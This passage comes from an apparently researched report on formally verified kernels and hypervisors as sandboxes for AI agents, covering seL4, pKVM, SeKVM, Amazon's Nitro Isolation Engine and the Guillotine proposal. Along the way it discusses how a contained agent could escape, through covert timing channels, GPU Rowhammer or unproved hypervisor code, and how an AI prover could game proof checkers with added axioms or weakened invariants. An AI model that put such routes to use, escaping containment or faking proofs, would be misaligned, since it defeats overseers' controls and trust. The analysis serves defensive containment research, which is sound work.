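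In *Ghost in the Android Shell*, Memarian, Simner and colleagues (2025) wrote the specification in C, the same language as pKVM. For each call to the hypervisor, the specification computes what the state should be afterward, and a test build compares this with the actual state. For example, if Android asks to share a page of memory with the hypervisor, the specification first checks that Android alone owns the page. It then adds one entry to Android's memory map and one to the hypervisor's, and any other change to those maps counts as an error.

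This work uncovered five bugs. Running the tests revealed one, and the researchers noticed the other four while reading the code closely enough to specify it. Random testing, at about 200,000 calls an hour for up to a day, also exposed nine errors in the specification. The project took about one person-year, compared with roughly 30 for pKVM's development. Memarian and colleagues say their method does not give the assurance of full verification, and it does not cover side channels or device management.

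Katsura, Memarian and Sewell (2026), in *Combining Agentic AI and Lightweight Formal Methods To Find Bugs*, then had an agent based on OpenAI's Codex write and refine specifications for a more recent version. The agent found four substantial, previously unknown bugs, some of which could leak a guest's memory or corrupt the hypervisor's own. Every bug the agent called serious was real. The experiment took less than a month of human work and a ChatGPT Pro subscription.

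The discovery of four bugs in pKVM is strong evidence for the second premise of the inevitable-bug argument, that a capable agent will find the bugs. It also shows that small codebases can still have bugs. pKVM has about 11,000 lines, roughly as many as seL4, and specialists had already studied an earlier version line by line. Some of the four bugs may have been in newer code, but *N* for pKVM was clearly not zero.

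A specification written for tests can also be used for proofs. In *Code-Specify-Test-Debug-Prove*, Aamer, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) used one specification language for run-time checks, automatic test generation and machine-checked proof on a component of a production hypervisor. With this approach, developers could start with tests and add proofs where they most need them.

### seL4's own record

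According to the seL4 Foundation, nobody has found a functional correctness defect in seL4's verified code since the team completed the proof in 2009, or an integrity defect since the integrity proof. The kernel has been in continuous use for more than a decade. Over the same period, developers found small defects in every class of code that the proofs don't cover, even in verified configurations.

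The release notes for versions 13, 14 and 16 list seven security-relevant defects. Four of them, including the kernel escape on x64, were in unverified builds. The other three involved cache management or register switching, which the proofs assume to be correct. These three include the crash and the register leak that the developers fixed in July 2026.

The third bug is harder to classify. On some Arm platforms, the kernel cleared a block of memory without making sure that the zeros moved from the cache to the memory chips. A program that bypassed the cache could still read the old contents. The flaw dated from version 4, and the seL4 Foundation fixed it in 2024. The Foundation considered an attack unlikely because secure systems already avoid reusing memory across security boundaries, but it acknowledged in its notes that the flaw "breaks functional correctness" in a sense. The C code did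 clear the memory, as the proof says, but the proof's model of memory has no caches. The record of zero defects applies to the code in that model, and a user could still have seen something that the specification forbids.

That 2024 release also fixed a crash in cache maintenance on unverified 64-bit Arm builds. According to its notes, 32-bit builds were not affected, but they already contained the similar flaw that the developers fixed in 2026. Finding the 2024 bug in a part of the kernel assumed to be correct evidently did not lead anyone to the 32-bit flaw.

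The seL4 12.0.0 release notes also describe a miscalculation in the boot code that could make the kernel fault. Proof work continues to reveal defects in code that the proofs do not yet cover. While extending the integrity proof to 64-bit Arm, Ryan Barry found that the kernel could undo a change that a virtual machine monitor had made to a guest's timer. The seL4 Foundation notes that Alison Felizzi found the same defect independently.

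The clean record of proved code is partly true by definition, because when a verified build misbehaves, developers trace the fault to an assumption. But a serious mistake in Isabelle, or in how its tools interpret C, could still have left a defect in a proved function. Years of use and testing have not exposed one, though nobody knows how many skilled attackers have looked.

The table sorts the bugs by cause. It leaves out pKVM, which has no full proof, and a few CompCert crashes for which Yang and colleagues give no location.

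| | False assumption | Specification gap | Unverified neighbouring code | Faulty tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompCert | 2 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar | 1 | 2 | 10 | 3 |
| lean-zip | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| seL4 (versions 13, 14 and 16) | 3 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 7 | 2 | 21 | 3 |

In the 33 cases, proved code never violated its specification while the assumptions held. Most of the bugs were in unverified code right next to the verified code, so that is the first place to look when building a sandbox on a verified kernel. The low count of specification gaps is less reassuring, because fuzzers detect crashes and wrong answers, and a missing requirement causes neither until somebody needs it.

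### Proofs from authors nobody trusts

All three faulty tools were part of IronFleet's verification software. The worst was a build program that misread the verifier's output and reported success if the prover crashed, even when the program being checked asserted something false. A packaging mistake crashed the prover for some users, so every program they checked would have passed. Fonseca and colleagues found the bug by accident, but a dishonest programmer could have exploited it, for example by making the prover run out of memory.

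Some proof engineers cite cases like this to argue that theorem proving is not adversarially robust. Its tools were built to catch honest mistakes, but an AI system trained to get proofs accepted may look for any way to do so, such as adding a convenient axiom or redefining a symbol so that a false statement looks true. Some proof assistants let the author mark a step as trusted, and Lean can run an author's code while it processes a file. Developers of another proof assistant, Agda, have fixed dozens of bugs that made it possible to prove false statements.

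An author can also cheat without touching the prover by proving something easier than what was asked. *Specula* (2026), a paper on using AI to write formal models of software, warns that an agent rewarded for matching a model to a program's recorded behaviour may weaken the invariants or adjust the model just to get a match.

*Escaping the Quicksand* (Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod, 2026) gives the main reply, which is that a small program containing no AI can check a finished proof. The proof therefore provides assurance even if an AI system wrote both it and the code, and nobody has to trust the author or the large, convenient software the author used. The bugs in IronFleet's tools are consistent with this, since none was in the part that does the logical reasoning. Defenders of Lean add that its core has no known holes, and that its weaknesses come from a lack of effort on this problem and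 could be fixed.

The small proof checker could also have a bug, so the argument that bugs are inevitable still applies, but on a much smaller scale. A checker has a far simpler job than a kernel, because it only reads a proof and accepts or rejects it, and it can run on an isolated machine. A cautious company could also run several checkers written by different teams, so that a false proof would have to be accepted by all of them.

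No proof checker can determine whether a theorem states the intended property. A trusted person has to write or read the statement, along with every definition it depends on and every axiom the proof uses. For this reason, some Lean users write their main theorem statements by hand and leave only the proofs to AI.

So far this problem hardly affects seL4, because people wrote its main proofs long before AI systems could. It would matter more if a company asked an AI system to write the missing proofs for x64 or IOMMUs, because the proofs might then be written by the same kind of system that the kernel is supposed to contain.

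## Attacks and measurements below the software

A kernel can follow its specification exactly and still fail to contain a program, because the processor and memory chips do things that the specification leaves out. Some of these leak information, which breaks confidentiality but does not change any program's memory. Others change the contents of memory, which breaks integrity and may let a program escape its sandbox.

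A leak does not by itself let an agent escape from seL4. An agent that read the kernel's whole table of capabilities would gain no rights from knowing its contents. But anyone who learns a password for an outside service can use it.

### Leaks through timing

A processor keeps recently used data in caches, which are small, fast memories between the core and main memory. It also records which way recent branches in a program went to predict the next ones. These stores affect how fast a program runs but not its results, so programmers and verifiers rely on a description of the processor that omits most of them.

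In the earlier example, a vault holds a password and an agent has no connection to the vault. If the two take turns on one core, the vault's memory accesses push some of the agent's data out of the cache. When the agent next runs, it reads that data more slowly, and which data is slow depends on which memory the vault used. If the vault's accesses depend on the password, the agent can learn something about the password without reading the vault's memory.

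This is a side channel, because the vault leaks by accident. In a covert channel, a program signals deliberately to an accomplice. An agent that handles confidential files but has no network access could signal this way to another agent that has it. *Time Protection* (Ge, Chothia and colleagues, 2018) treats covert channels as the worst case, since the two programs cooperate to leak as much as possible. It also notes that nobody can prevent covert channels between cloud customers whose virtual machines can both reach the outside world.

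Modern processors make the problem worse by executing instructions early. *Global Microprocessor Correctness in the Presence of Transient Execution* (2025) explains that they predict which way a branch will go and continue before the branch is resolved, and that they run some instructions out of order. If a prediction was wrong, the processor discards the results, but the discarded instructions have already changed the cache, and timing memory accesses can reveal those changes.

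In January 2018 researchers disclosed Meltdown and Spectre, two attacks that use this effect. On processors with the Meltdown flaw, a program could briefly compute with a value it had no permission to read, and the value left a trace in the cache. Operating systems commonly mapped all physical memory into every program's address space and relied on permissions to protect it, so Meltdown effectively broke the isolation between programs. seL4's design also includes such a mapping, and its proofs could not have revealed the danger because in their model a blocked access has no effect.

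Spectre causes wrong predictions in someone else's code, which then handles its secrets in a way its author never intended. Benign software can thus become the sender in a covert channel. *Enter, Exit, Page Fault, Leak* (2025), a paper on testing processors for such leaks, cites five later attacks of this family: Foreshadow (2018), Retbleed and Branch History Injection (both 2022), Inception (2023) and Pathfinder (2024).

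### Closing the channels in seL4

Ge and colleagues, including Gernot Heiser, wanted the kernel to close timing channels without any help from applications. Their principle is that isolated domains must either have separate shares of a piece of hardware or take turns with it, and if they take turns, the kernel must reset it in between. They built this into an experimental version of seL4, which protects domains in several ways:

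- When a domain's turn ends, the kernel clears the small caches inside the core, the stored address translations and the branch predictors.
- The larger caches would take too long to clear, so the kernel divides them among the domains.
- Each domain gets its own copy of the kernel's code and nearly all its data. With a shared copy, the kernel's own use of the cache would reveal which system calls another domain had made.
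- Clearing a cache takes longer if it holds more unsaved data, so the kernel always waits a fixed time before it starts the next domain.
- Each device interrupt belongs to one domain, and the kernel switches it off while the others run.

Page colouring divides the larger caches. The physical address of a block of memory determines which part of the cache can hold it, and blocks that compete for the same part have the same colour. The kernel gives different domains memory of different colours. If a cache has size *S* and *w* places for each group of competing addresses, and memory blocks have size *P*, there are *S* / (*wP*) colours. On the Arm board in the experiments, the cache has 1 MiB / (16 × 4 KiB) = 16 colours, so at most 16 agents could have separate shares of it.

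To measure leakage, Ge and colleagues wrote a sender and a receiver for each piece of hardware and estimated how much information the receiver got from each signal, in millibits (thousandths of a bit). Because noise can look like a small leak, they shuffled the data 100 times to break any real connection between signal and timing, and calculated how large an estimate chance alone could produce. The table gives this threshold in brackets, and an estimate above it suggests a real leak.

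| Channel | Intel, unprotected | Intel, protected | Arm, unprotected | Arm, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 data cache | 4,000 | 0.6 (0.6) | 2,000 | 30.2 (39.7) |
| Level 1 instruction cache | 300 | 0.8 (0.5) | 2,500 | 4.9 (5.2) |
| Stored address translations | 2,300 | 16.8 (23.9) | 600 | 1.9 (2.2) |
| Branch targets | 1,500 | 0.4 (0.4) | 7.5 | 62.2 (73.5) |
| Branch history | 1,000 | 0.0 (0.0) | 1,000 | 0.2 (54.4) |
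| Level 2 cache | 2,700 | 50.5 (3.7) | 1,900 | 1.4 (1.4) |

Most of the leaks shrank to the level of noise. The main exception was Intel's level 2 cache, where about 50 millibits remained. The researchers attributed this to the prefetcher, which loads data before a program asks for it, and switching it off reduced the leak to 6.4 millibits. Some of the Arm results are weak evidence. For branch targets, the noise threshold was about ten times the original leak, so the experiment could not have shown whether the protection worked.

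In another test on the Intel machine, the sender signalled through its choice of system calls. With a shared kernel, the receiver learned 0.79 bits every 2 milliseconds, or 395 bits a second, enough in principle to pass on a 256-bit encryption key in under a second. Separate kernels cut this to 0.6 millibits, or about 0.3 bits a second at the same pace. Ge and colleagues consider anything under 1 millibit closed or negligible, but this result was above its noise threshold of 0.1 millibits. If the leak is real, a perfectly efficient sender could pass on the key in about 14 minutes, and many agents run for longer than that.

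The protection had little effect on speed. Switching domains on the Intel machine took 30 microseconds instead of less than one, and the kernel padded this to about 59. With turns of 10 milliseconds, the padded switch takes about 0.6% of the processor's time. Standard benchmark programs that shared a core with an attacker ran between 5.5% slower and 5.8% faster than without protection. Some ran faster because the attacker could no longer push their data out of the cache. Passing a message between programs took 13 to 15% longer on Arm and almost the same time on Intel.

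All of this assumes that domains take turns. If they run simultaneously on different cores, one can signal to another by keeping the memory bus busy, and Ge and colleagues thought this was probably impossible to prevent on current hardware. Full confinement therefore requires using one core, or giving all the cores to one domain at a time. Time protection would not have stopped Meltdown, because a Meltdown attacker reads the trace in its own part of the cache during its own turn.

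### What the processor must provide

Trustworthy Systems' *Time Protection* states that complete time protection is "not possible on present hardware". *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (Sison, 2026) lists what the x86 and Arm processors that the group examined lacked. They had no instruction to clear some of the state inside the core, and sometimes no way to switch off the feature concerned. On x86, no instruction cleared the level 1 caches without also clearing all the others. None of the processors had a hardware mechanism for waiting until a fixed time.

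Designers can add these features with little loss of performance. *Systematic Prevention of On-Core Timing Channels by Full Temporal Partitioning* (Wistoff and Schneider, 2022) describes a new instruction, `fence.t`, that clears all such state in a core and makes every switch take the same time. On a simple open-source RISC-V processor running an experimental version of seL4, it reduced performance by about 2% and needed almost no extra hardware. *fence.t.s* (Wistoff, Heiser and Benini, 2024) adapts the idea to a faster processor that executes instructions out of order, where it reduced performance by 1.0%. According to Sison, a RISC-V research platform called Cheshire now has all the missing features, including a large cache that the kernel can divide into unequal parts and clear one part at a time. A RISC-V task group is considering `fence.t` for the standard instruction set, but none of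 this work helps companies whose servers use x86 or Arm processors.

### Proving the absence of timing leaks

A proof about timing seems to need an exact model of the caches. Manufacturers don't publish one, and it would be too complicated to reason about anyway. Buckley, Sison and colleagues (2023), in *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels*, avoid the problem by overestimating. Let *T* be the set of all addresses that the kernel might touch while it works for one domain, and let *P* be the memory that belongs to that domain. The verifier proves:

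*T* ⊆ *P*

Whatever their order, the accesses can then disturb only the domain's own share of the large caches and the state inside the core. The next domain never uses that share, and the kernel clears the core's state before the next domain starts. The switch also takes a fixed time, so the next domain has nothing left to measure.

Buckley and colleagues proved in Isabelle that any kernel meeting their conditions has this property, provided the hardware clears everything it is supposed to. The theorem covers one core and domains that never communicate. Measurements on a RISC-V processor were consistent with the theorem, and separate kernel copies reduced one leak from 9.6 millibits to 0.1, the noise level.

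The work also exposed a mistake in the 2018 design that the original tests had not revealed. During each switch between domains, that version loaded the kernel's few remaining shared data into the cache to put the cache into a known state. Buckley and colleagues concluded that no series of ordinary memory accesses can do this reliably unless one knows the cache's rule for discarding data.

Nobody has yet proved that seL4 itself meets the conditions. The first attempt added a record of touched addresses to the kernel's specification. This broke many existing proofs, which depend on certain operations changing nothing, because those operations now changed the record. Sison (2026), in *Where are we with Time Protection*, counts more than 685 breakages left after the team had repaired some. The team has since switched to a fixed set of addresses for each domain and an invariant that the kernel's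 references never point outside that set. In September 2026 the proof for the abstract specification was still in progress, with the C code to follow. Work had also stopped until new funding in January 2025 allowed it to restart.

Most real systems need some communication between domains, which brings the problem back. Suppose the policy lets domain A send data to domain B through shared memory but doesn't let B send anything back. B changes the cache when it reads the data, and A can detect the change. Copying the data between separate buffers closes this channel but adds about 19 to 34% overhead per page of memory.

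### A processor with its own isolation proof

Lau, Bourgeat and colleagues at MIT and EPFL started from the hardware instead. *Specification and Verification of Strong Timing Isolation of Hardware Enclaves* (2024) presents their design for a small processor and a proof that it isolates enclaves, which are programs with their own private memory. Their definition of isolation resembles Rushby's for separation kernels, in which each program must behave as if it had its own machine, but it also covers timing, down to the clock cycle.

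Let *M* be the shared machine and *M*₁ and *M*₂ two imaginary separate ones, each holding only one enclave's secrets. Leaving aside how enclaves start and stop, the theorem requires that for every possible behaviour *w* of the outside world:

output(*M*, *w*) = merge(output(*M*₁, *w*), output(*M*₂, *w*))

The two sides must agree in every cycle. *M*₁ has no access to the second enclave's secrets, so the timing of its output cannot depend on them. The specification does not list caches, predictors or any other source of leaks. A leak through any channel, including one that nobody has discovered, would make the equation false.

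The processor has two RISC-V cores, and much of its design gives up efficient sharing. Each enclave has a fixed region of memory, and a hardware monitor blocks requests outside it. The cores take turns accessing memory on a fixed schedule, even if one has no request pending. When a core changes enclaves, it erases everything that could affect the next one, except what the rules explicitly allow to pass.

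The design has about 2,400 lines, its specification 280, and the proof about 12,500. The proof shows only that enclaves don't interfere with each other, not that the processor computes correct results, and this narrower scope makes it easier to maintain. Adding a better branch predictor took about a day and required no change to the proof written by hand. Adding caches took three to four weeks.

Instead of clearing a cache at every switch, a designer could label each entry with a counter value and increase the counter at each switch, so that old entries no longer match. The counter eventually runs out of digits and restarts from zero, and very old entries become valid again. A proof is useful here because a test might never run long enough to reach this point, whereas the specification rules the design out.

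Lau and colleagues exclude physical channels such as power use, and an enclave in their prototype can keep its core indefinitely. They ran a toy password manager on the design in simulation. A server processor is far more complicated, so the result is stronger evidence that such isolation is possible than that it will soon be commercially available.

### When memory changes by itself

Memory can still be corrupted even if nothing leaks. Memory chips store bits as small electric charges arranged in rows, and very frequent accesses to one row can flip a bit in a neighbouring row, an effect called Rowhammer. A program can cause this by accessing only its own memory, which the page tables allow. But if the neighbouring row holds a page table, one changed bit can make a read-only entry writable or point it to another program's memory. Hardware with this weakness may therefore add to *N*, the number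 of exploitable flaws, even under a perfect kernel.

Researchers have recently produced the effect in the memory of graphics processors (GPUs), which do most AI computation. *GPUHammer* (2025) reports eight flipped bits on an NVIDIA A6000 and none on an A100 or an RTX 3080. *GPUThor* (September 2026) describes a method that causes 500 to 23,500 times as many flips as earlier GPU attacks, on four NVIDIA models including the A6000. A GPU that showed no flips in the 2025 tests may have done so only because the attack was weak.

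*GPUThor* also defeats error-correcting memory, the usual defence. It stores extra bits with each piece of data, typically enough to repair one flipped bit and detect two. The new attack flips two or three bits together, which makes it practical to crash the system or gain privileges even with error correction on. These flips happen in the GPU's own memory, not in the main memory where a kernel keeps its page tables, so how much they help an agent escape depends on what the GPU can access.

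### Where an AI system's computation takes place

In most agents, the model runs on GPUs and produces text, including commands. A separate sandbox, often on a different machine, runs the commands and returns the results. The sandbox needs only an ordinary processor unless the agent's own programs use a GPU. Any exploit the agent writes would run in the sandbox, so a verified kernel can be useful there even though no kernel proof covers GPUs.

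Confining the model's own computation is harder. *Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) describes a typical service in which GPUs do most of the calculation, while ordinary processors distribute requests, move data to and from the GPUs, and manage the model's access to outside services. The trusted computing base then includes the GPU, its large driver and whatever limits the GPU's direct access to main memory. An IOMMU can keep the GPU out of the kernel's memory, but it does not separate two programs that share the GPU's own memory.

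A model has less control over its own computation than over programs it writes. Engineers choose the operations the GPU performs, and the model mostly affects the numbers that go into them. Rowhammer requires control over which addresses the GPU accesses and how often, so an attack through the model's own computation seems much less likely than one through a program it writes. The most dangerous arrangement is probably to give an agent a GPU in its tool sandbox, which an agent would need in order to train other models. The agent could then write and run any GPU program, and the sandbox's security would also depend on the GPU and its driver.

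### Guillotine

Mickens and colleagues propose new hardware, called Guillotine, for confining a model that may be trying to escape. The model and the hypervisor run on different processor cores with separate caches and memory, and no wire connects the model's cores to the hypervisor's memory. This separation removes the timing channels that come from sharing a core or a cache. It should also prevent Rowhammer attacks on the hypervisor if the two memories are on separate chips. The hypervisor can pause the model's cores, inspect their memory and erase any hidden state.

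The model cannot operate a GPU or any other device directly. It writes a request into a small shared area of memory, and the hypervisor checks the request and passes it on. The model's cores also cannot turn data into executable code, a rule intended to stop a model from improving itself.

Guillotine has six levels of isolation, from normal operation to physically destroying the machine, such as by fire or flooding. Seven administrators control the level. Three can tighten it, but loosening it takes five, in case the model has manipulated some of them. If the hypervisor and the administrators' console lose contact, the system shuts down and disconnects its cables.

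Mickens and colleagues want a formally verified hypervisor and cite seL4 as evidence that this is feasible. They acknowledge that writing verified software takes a lot of work but think it is worthwhile here. Their hypervisor can also be simpler than a traditional one because it doesn't have to share processor cores among guests. But if the hypervisor operates the GPU for the model, the GPU's large driver becomes part of the trusted code. The trusted code also includes a misbehaviour detector, whose design the proposal leaves open.

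Guillotine is a design without a prototype or measurements, and it needs new chips as well as laws that require companies to use them. Checking every request to a GPU could be slow. The ban on new code suits a model's own computation but not an agent's tools, since a coding agent writes and runs new programs all the time. Those programs would still need a separate sandbox.

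## Verified hypervisors and field trials

Guillotine exists only on paper, but engineers have built verified isolation into working aircraft and, since June 2026, into a commercial cloud. The aircraft work was part of High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a programme that DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran from 2012 to 2017. Its teams rebuilt the software of real vehicles, and a red team of hired attackers tried to take the vehicles over.

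### An attack on a helicopter

The vehicles included a small quadcopter, military trucks and the Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized Boeing helicopter that can fly without a pilot. *Hacker-Proof Code Confirmed* (Hartnett, 2016) reports that when the programme began, the red team could have taken over the helicopter about as easily as a home wireless network. Engineers then rebuilt its software around seL4. When the red team attacked the rebuilt helicopter in the summer of 2015, it had six weeks and started with control of one part of the computer system, but it never reached the flight controls.

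*Formally Verified Software in the Real World* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2018) explains how engineers can do such a rebuild while keeping most of the existing software. They first move the software, together with its Linux system, into a virtual machine on seL4. Then they divide it among several virtual machines, and finally turn some critical parts into small programs that run directly on the kernel. In February 2017 the helicopter flew a mission, with a safety pilot aboard, while rogue camera software and a virus from an infected USB stick attacked its mission computer. The attacks compromised some subsystems but did not affect flight safety.

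Most of the software on that computer was not formally verified. Even the kernel may have been an unverified build, because it had to host virtual machines, and seL4's proofs cover such builds only on Arm processors. The trial therefore tested a design that an AI sandbox also needs, in which a small kernel confines large, untrustworthy programs.

The comparison with the original helicopter makes the result more convincing because it shows that the attackers were competent. But the engineers had changed both the system's layout and its kernel. Nobody attacked a version with the new layout on an unverified microkernel, so the trial cannot show how much of the improvement came from formal verification.

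One failed attack is also weak evidence that a break-in is unlikely. If a red team of this skill had a 50% chance of breaking in within six weeks, it would still fail half the time. To show with 95% confidence that the chance was below 1%, DARPA would have needed about 300 independent trials without a break-in. That many trials would be unaffordable with human teams. AI agents make them less impractical, as Anthropic's cheap repeated runs against OpenBSD suggest, although copies of one model may all miss the same flaw.

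### Proving an old hypervisor or writing a new one

From 2007, Microsoft worked with German research groups to verify Hyper-V, its commercial hypervisor, which had about 100,000 lines of C and assembly. *Verifying the Microsoft Hyper-V Hypervisor with VCC* (Leinenbach and Santen, 2009) describes how verifiers annotated the C code with preconditions, postconditions and invariants, which a tool called VCC turned into logical goals for an automatic solver. The project ended with only part of the code verified.

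A proof that covers only some of a hypervisor's functions can expose bugs, but it doesn't guarantee isolation. All of the hypervisor's code runs with the same privilege, so a memory error in an unproved function can overwrite data that the proved functions depend on.

Researchers at Yale instead wrote a new kernel designed to be verified. *CertiKOS* (Gu, Shao and colleagues, 2016) presents a kernel of about 6,500 lines that can run Linux as a guest. Its functional correctness proof covers several processor cores running kernel code at once, which seL4's proofs still do not. The proof is built in layers. Code in each layer relies only on the specification of the layer below, so once the lower code is proved correct, the verifier can ignore how it works.

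CertiKOS lacks most of the features cloud companies expect from a hypervisor, and Hyper-V was too large to verify completely. The next idea was to keep a large hypervisor but remove its control over the virtual machines.

### How SeKVM divides the work

KVM is the hypervisor built into Linux, and the two together have more than 2 million lines of code. *A Secure and Formally Verified Linux KVM Hypervisor* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) presented a version called SeKVM, in which fewer than 4,000 of those lines need a proof.

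The verified version of KVM for Arm processors splits the hypervisor into a core, KCore, and KServ, which contains everything else, including the host's Linux kernel. KCore has 3,400 lines of C and 400 of assembly, and uses a previously verified cryptographic library. It runs at a higher privilege level than KServ and controls all access to the virtual machines. KServ can still manage devices and schedule the virtual machines, but to give a machine more memory, it must send a request to KCore, which checks the request and writes the entry in the second-stage page table.

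The proof has two parts, both in the proof assistant Coq. The first shows that KCore's code refines its specification, using layers like those of CertiKOS. Let *L*₀ be a model of the processor, *M*₁, *M*₂ and *M*₃ pieces of KCore's code, and *L*₁, *L*₂ and *L*₃ their specifications. Writing *M*@*L* for code *M* running on top of layer *L*, the verifiers prove:

*M*₁@*L*₀ ⊑ *L*₁,  *M*₂@*L*₁ ⊑ *L*₂,  *M*₃@*L*₂ ⊑ *L*₃

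Here ⊑ means "refines". Together, these results show that all the code, running on the model of the real machine, refines the top specification *L*₃. The second part starts from *L*₃ and shows that every virtual machine's data stays confidential and intact whatever KServ and the other virtual machines do, so bugs in KServ can't endanger that data.

Most of the bugs that the verifiers found in KCore appeared in the second part of the proof, when the code already matched its specification but the specification was insecure. The x64 build of seL4 still lacks security theorems, so its specification could also be insecure.

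Several cores create a problem that ordinary refinement can miss. Suppose KCore must record that page *g* of a virtual machine corresponds to page *p* of physical memory. Li and colleagues compare a correct version of the code with a faulty one:

- Correct: write *g* → *p*.
- Faulty: write *g* → *p* + 1, then write *g* → *p*.

Both versions hold a lock while they work and leave the table in the same final state, so a proof that compares only the states before and after would accept either. But the lock applies only to KCore's code, not to the processor's translation unit. The same virtual machine, running on a second core, can therefore use the wrong entry in the instant before KCore corrects it. If page *p* + 1 belongs to another customer, the virtual machine can read that customer's data.

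CertiKOS's method would have accepted the faulty version because its model leaves out translation hardware that reads a shared table while the kernel is changing it. SeKVM's method requires the specification to include every intermediate change that another core could see. The faulty code makes an extra change, so its proof fails.

Ordinary noninterference is also too strict for a working hypervisor. When a virtual machine sends an encrypted file through a network card that KServ manages, the bytes KServ receives depend on the machine's private data, so ordinary noninterference would count this as a leak. The verifiers replace each value that a machine releases on purpose with a number from an imaginary generator, whose output depends only on who reads it. Any influence the private data still has must be an unintended leak, and they prove there is none. The theorem does not protect a machine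 that sends its secrets out unencrypted.

Li and colleagues report that SeKVM slows real applications only modestly. It runs several unmodified operating systems at once, each on several cores, and works with Linux's device drivers. Its threat model includes devices that misuse DMA, whereas seL4's proofs hold only if devices do not. SeKVM's threat model excludes side channels, and its proofs depend on the compiler, the machine model and Coq being correct.

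The theorem shows that KCore protects virtual machines from the host and from each other. Someone who runs an AI agent in one of them may care more about protecting everything else from the agent. If the agent uses a bug in KServ to take over the host's Linux kernel, it gains the host's network connection and whatever the host keeps on disk. KCore would still keep it out of the other machines' memory, which matters to a cloud customer but wouldn't help a laboratory that wanted to keep the agent off the internet. In the two-capability example on seL4, a small gateway program controlled the network card, whereas in SeKVM more than 2 million lines of unproved code control it. Google's pKVM divides the work in a similar way without a full proof, and its small core has had serious bugs too.

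### Amazon's Nitro Isolation Engine

Amazon Web Services (AWS) now uses this kind of division commercially. It rents out virtual machines on servers that many customers share, and since 2017 its Nitro Hypervisor has isolated those machines from one another. The hypervisor also contains device drivers and business logic, and it was not designed for verification. According to Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation*, AWS therefore moved the code that enforces isolation into a small new component, the Nitro Isolation Engine.

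In *Nitro Isolation Engine*, Mulligan (2025) announced the work to other researchers on 9 December 2025 and named seL4, CertiKOS and SeKVM among its inspirations. The engine became generally available in June 2026 on servers with Graviton5, Amazon's 192-core Arm processor. It is always on, so customers get it without changing their software.

The engine sits beneath the rest of the Nitro Hypervisor and controls the second-stage page tables. The hypervisor still creates virtual machines, allocates resources, schedules the machines, and moves them between servers, but it no longer has direct access to their memory or registers. For any operation that touches these, it must send a request to the engine, which checks the request before acting. The engine also erases a guest's memory before anyone else can use it.

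AWS wrote the engine in Rust, a language whose compiler rejects many memory errors. The verifiers used a restricted form called μRust, which omits some of Rust's more complicated features, and defined its exact meaning in Isabelle/HOL, the proof assistant used to verify seL4. Each function has a contract that gives a precondition and describes the state the function must leave. The proof must show that the function always finishes in that state, which also rules out crashes and memory errors.

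The method works backwards through the code. For each operation, it computes the weakest precondition, meaning the least that must be true beforehand for the operation to go right. Take the addition *x* + *y* with 64-bit numbers. The result must fit in 64 bits, so the weakest precondition is:

*x* + *y* < 2⁶⁴

If the contract guarantees that *x* and *y* are both below 2⁶³, the condition follows and the proof can continue. Without any guarantee about them, the proof stops here, as the proof of the five-line copying function did at the missing length check.

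Even trivial cases need long contracts. Amazon Science gives the example of a virtual processor that sends the engine a request to switch it on. The processor must already be on to send the request, so the engine returns the error code `AlreadyOn`. The contract must also specify that nothing else in the system has changed and that several earlier checks have succeeded.

A separate proof covers confidentiality and integrity. It uses a more abstract specification, linked to the contracts by refinement, in which each request to the engine is a single step. The confidentiality theorem resembles seL4's but exempts information that the guest is permitted to release. Under the integrity theorem, an operation on one virtual machine does not affect another's private state.

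Treating each request as a single step needs some justification on a processor with 192 cores. Mulligan reports separate proofs, in two other tools called Iris and Verus, of the locks and barriers that coordinate the cores. *Developing provably correct Rust code with Verus* (Parno, 2026) also describes Amazon's use of Verus on key components of the engine. Verified locks are necessary but not sufficient, since the faulty page table update in SeKVM's example was made under a lock. How the engine's proof treats hardware that reads a page table during a change therefore matters as much as the locks. Amazon Science left its full account of concurrent code for later articles.

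### What "all operations" covered

In December 2025 Mulligan wrote that the engine "behaves as specified for all operations", citing virtual machine creation, memory mapping and abort handling as examples. The models and proofs then came to about 260,000 lines. At the launch in June, Saidi described a narrower result in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*. The verification covered the hypercalls for a virtual machine's core life cycle (starting, running and shutting down). AWS planned to extend the proofs to all the engine's major components that affect security.

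Becker, Chong and colleagues gave the most exact list in an abstract for a 2026 theorem-proving conference. The total had reached about 330,000 lines by then.

| Part of the engine | Proof in 2026 | Why an attacker might try it |
|---|---|---|
| Core virtual machine management | Yes | It decides which memory a guest gets |
| Guest power management | Yes | Guests call it directly |
| Utility hypercalls | Various ones | They add ways into the engine |
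| Handling of aborts (failed memory accesses) | A subset | A guest can cause an abort whenever it likes |
| Management of PCI devices, such as network cards | Not yet | Devices may use DMA |
| Virtual interrupt controller | Not yet | A guest's kernel uses it all the time |

The abstract contains this list and repeats the phrase "all operations". These are consistent only if the phrase means all the operations verified so far. The proofs grew by 70,000 lines, or 27%, after the announcement, so coverage in December was almost certainly no wider than in June. Anyone who read only the announcement would have overestimated the coverage.

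The broader wording still appears elsewhere. Wilson (2026) claimed "No logical errors in isolation enforcement" in *Overview of the AWS Nitro System*, slides for a computing summit in June, without mentioning the limit. Saidi calls Nitro the first formally verified cloud hypervisor, although the proofs cover part of one of its components. Amazon Science refers readers to an AWS whitepaper on the engine for the proof's scope and assumptions.

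The gaps matter for containment because a hostile guest can reach some of the unproved code. An agent that controls its own Linux kernel can trigger unusual aborts and send strange commands to its interrupt controller as often as it likes. Rust makes a memory error there less likely, but a logic error could still give a guest access it should not have. In the earlier formula, *N* should be much smaller than for an ordinary hypervisor, but the proofs do not make it zero.

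Saidi lists the correctness of the Rust compiler and the hardware among the proof's assumptions. For some builds, the seL4 team avoided having to assume a correct compiler by checking the machine code, but AWS has reported no such check for the engine. For the hardware, the proof relies on a formal description of the Graviton5 architecture. Amazon Science's *Isabelle/HOL* mentions that the team generated runnable code from its specifications and used it to test conformance. AWS also has an advantage over the seL4 developers because it designs the processor and does not have to guess at undocumented features.

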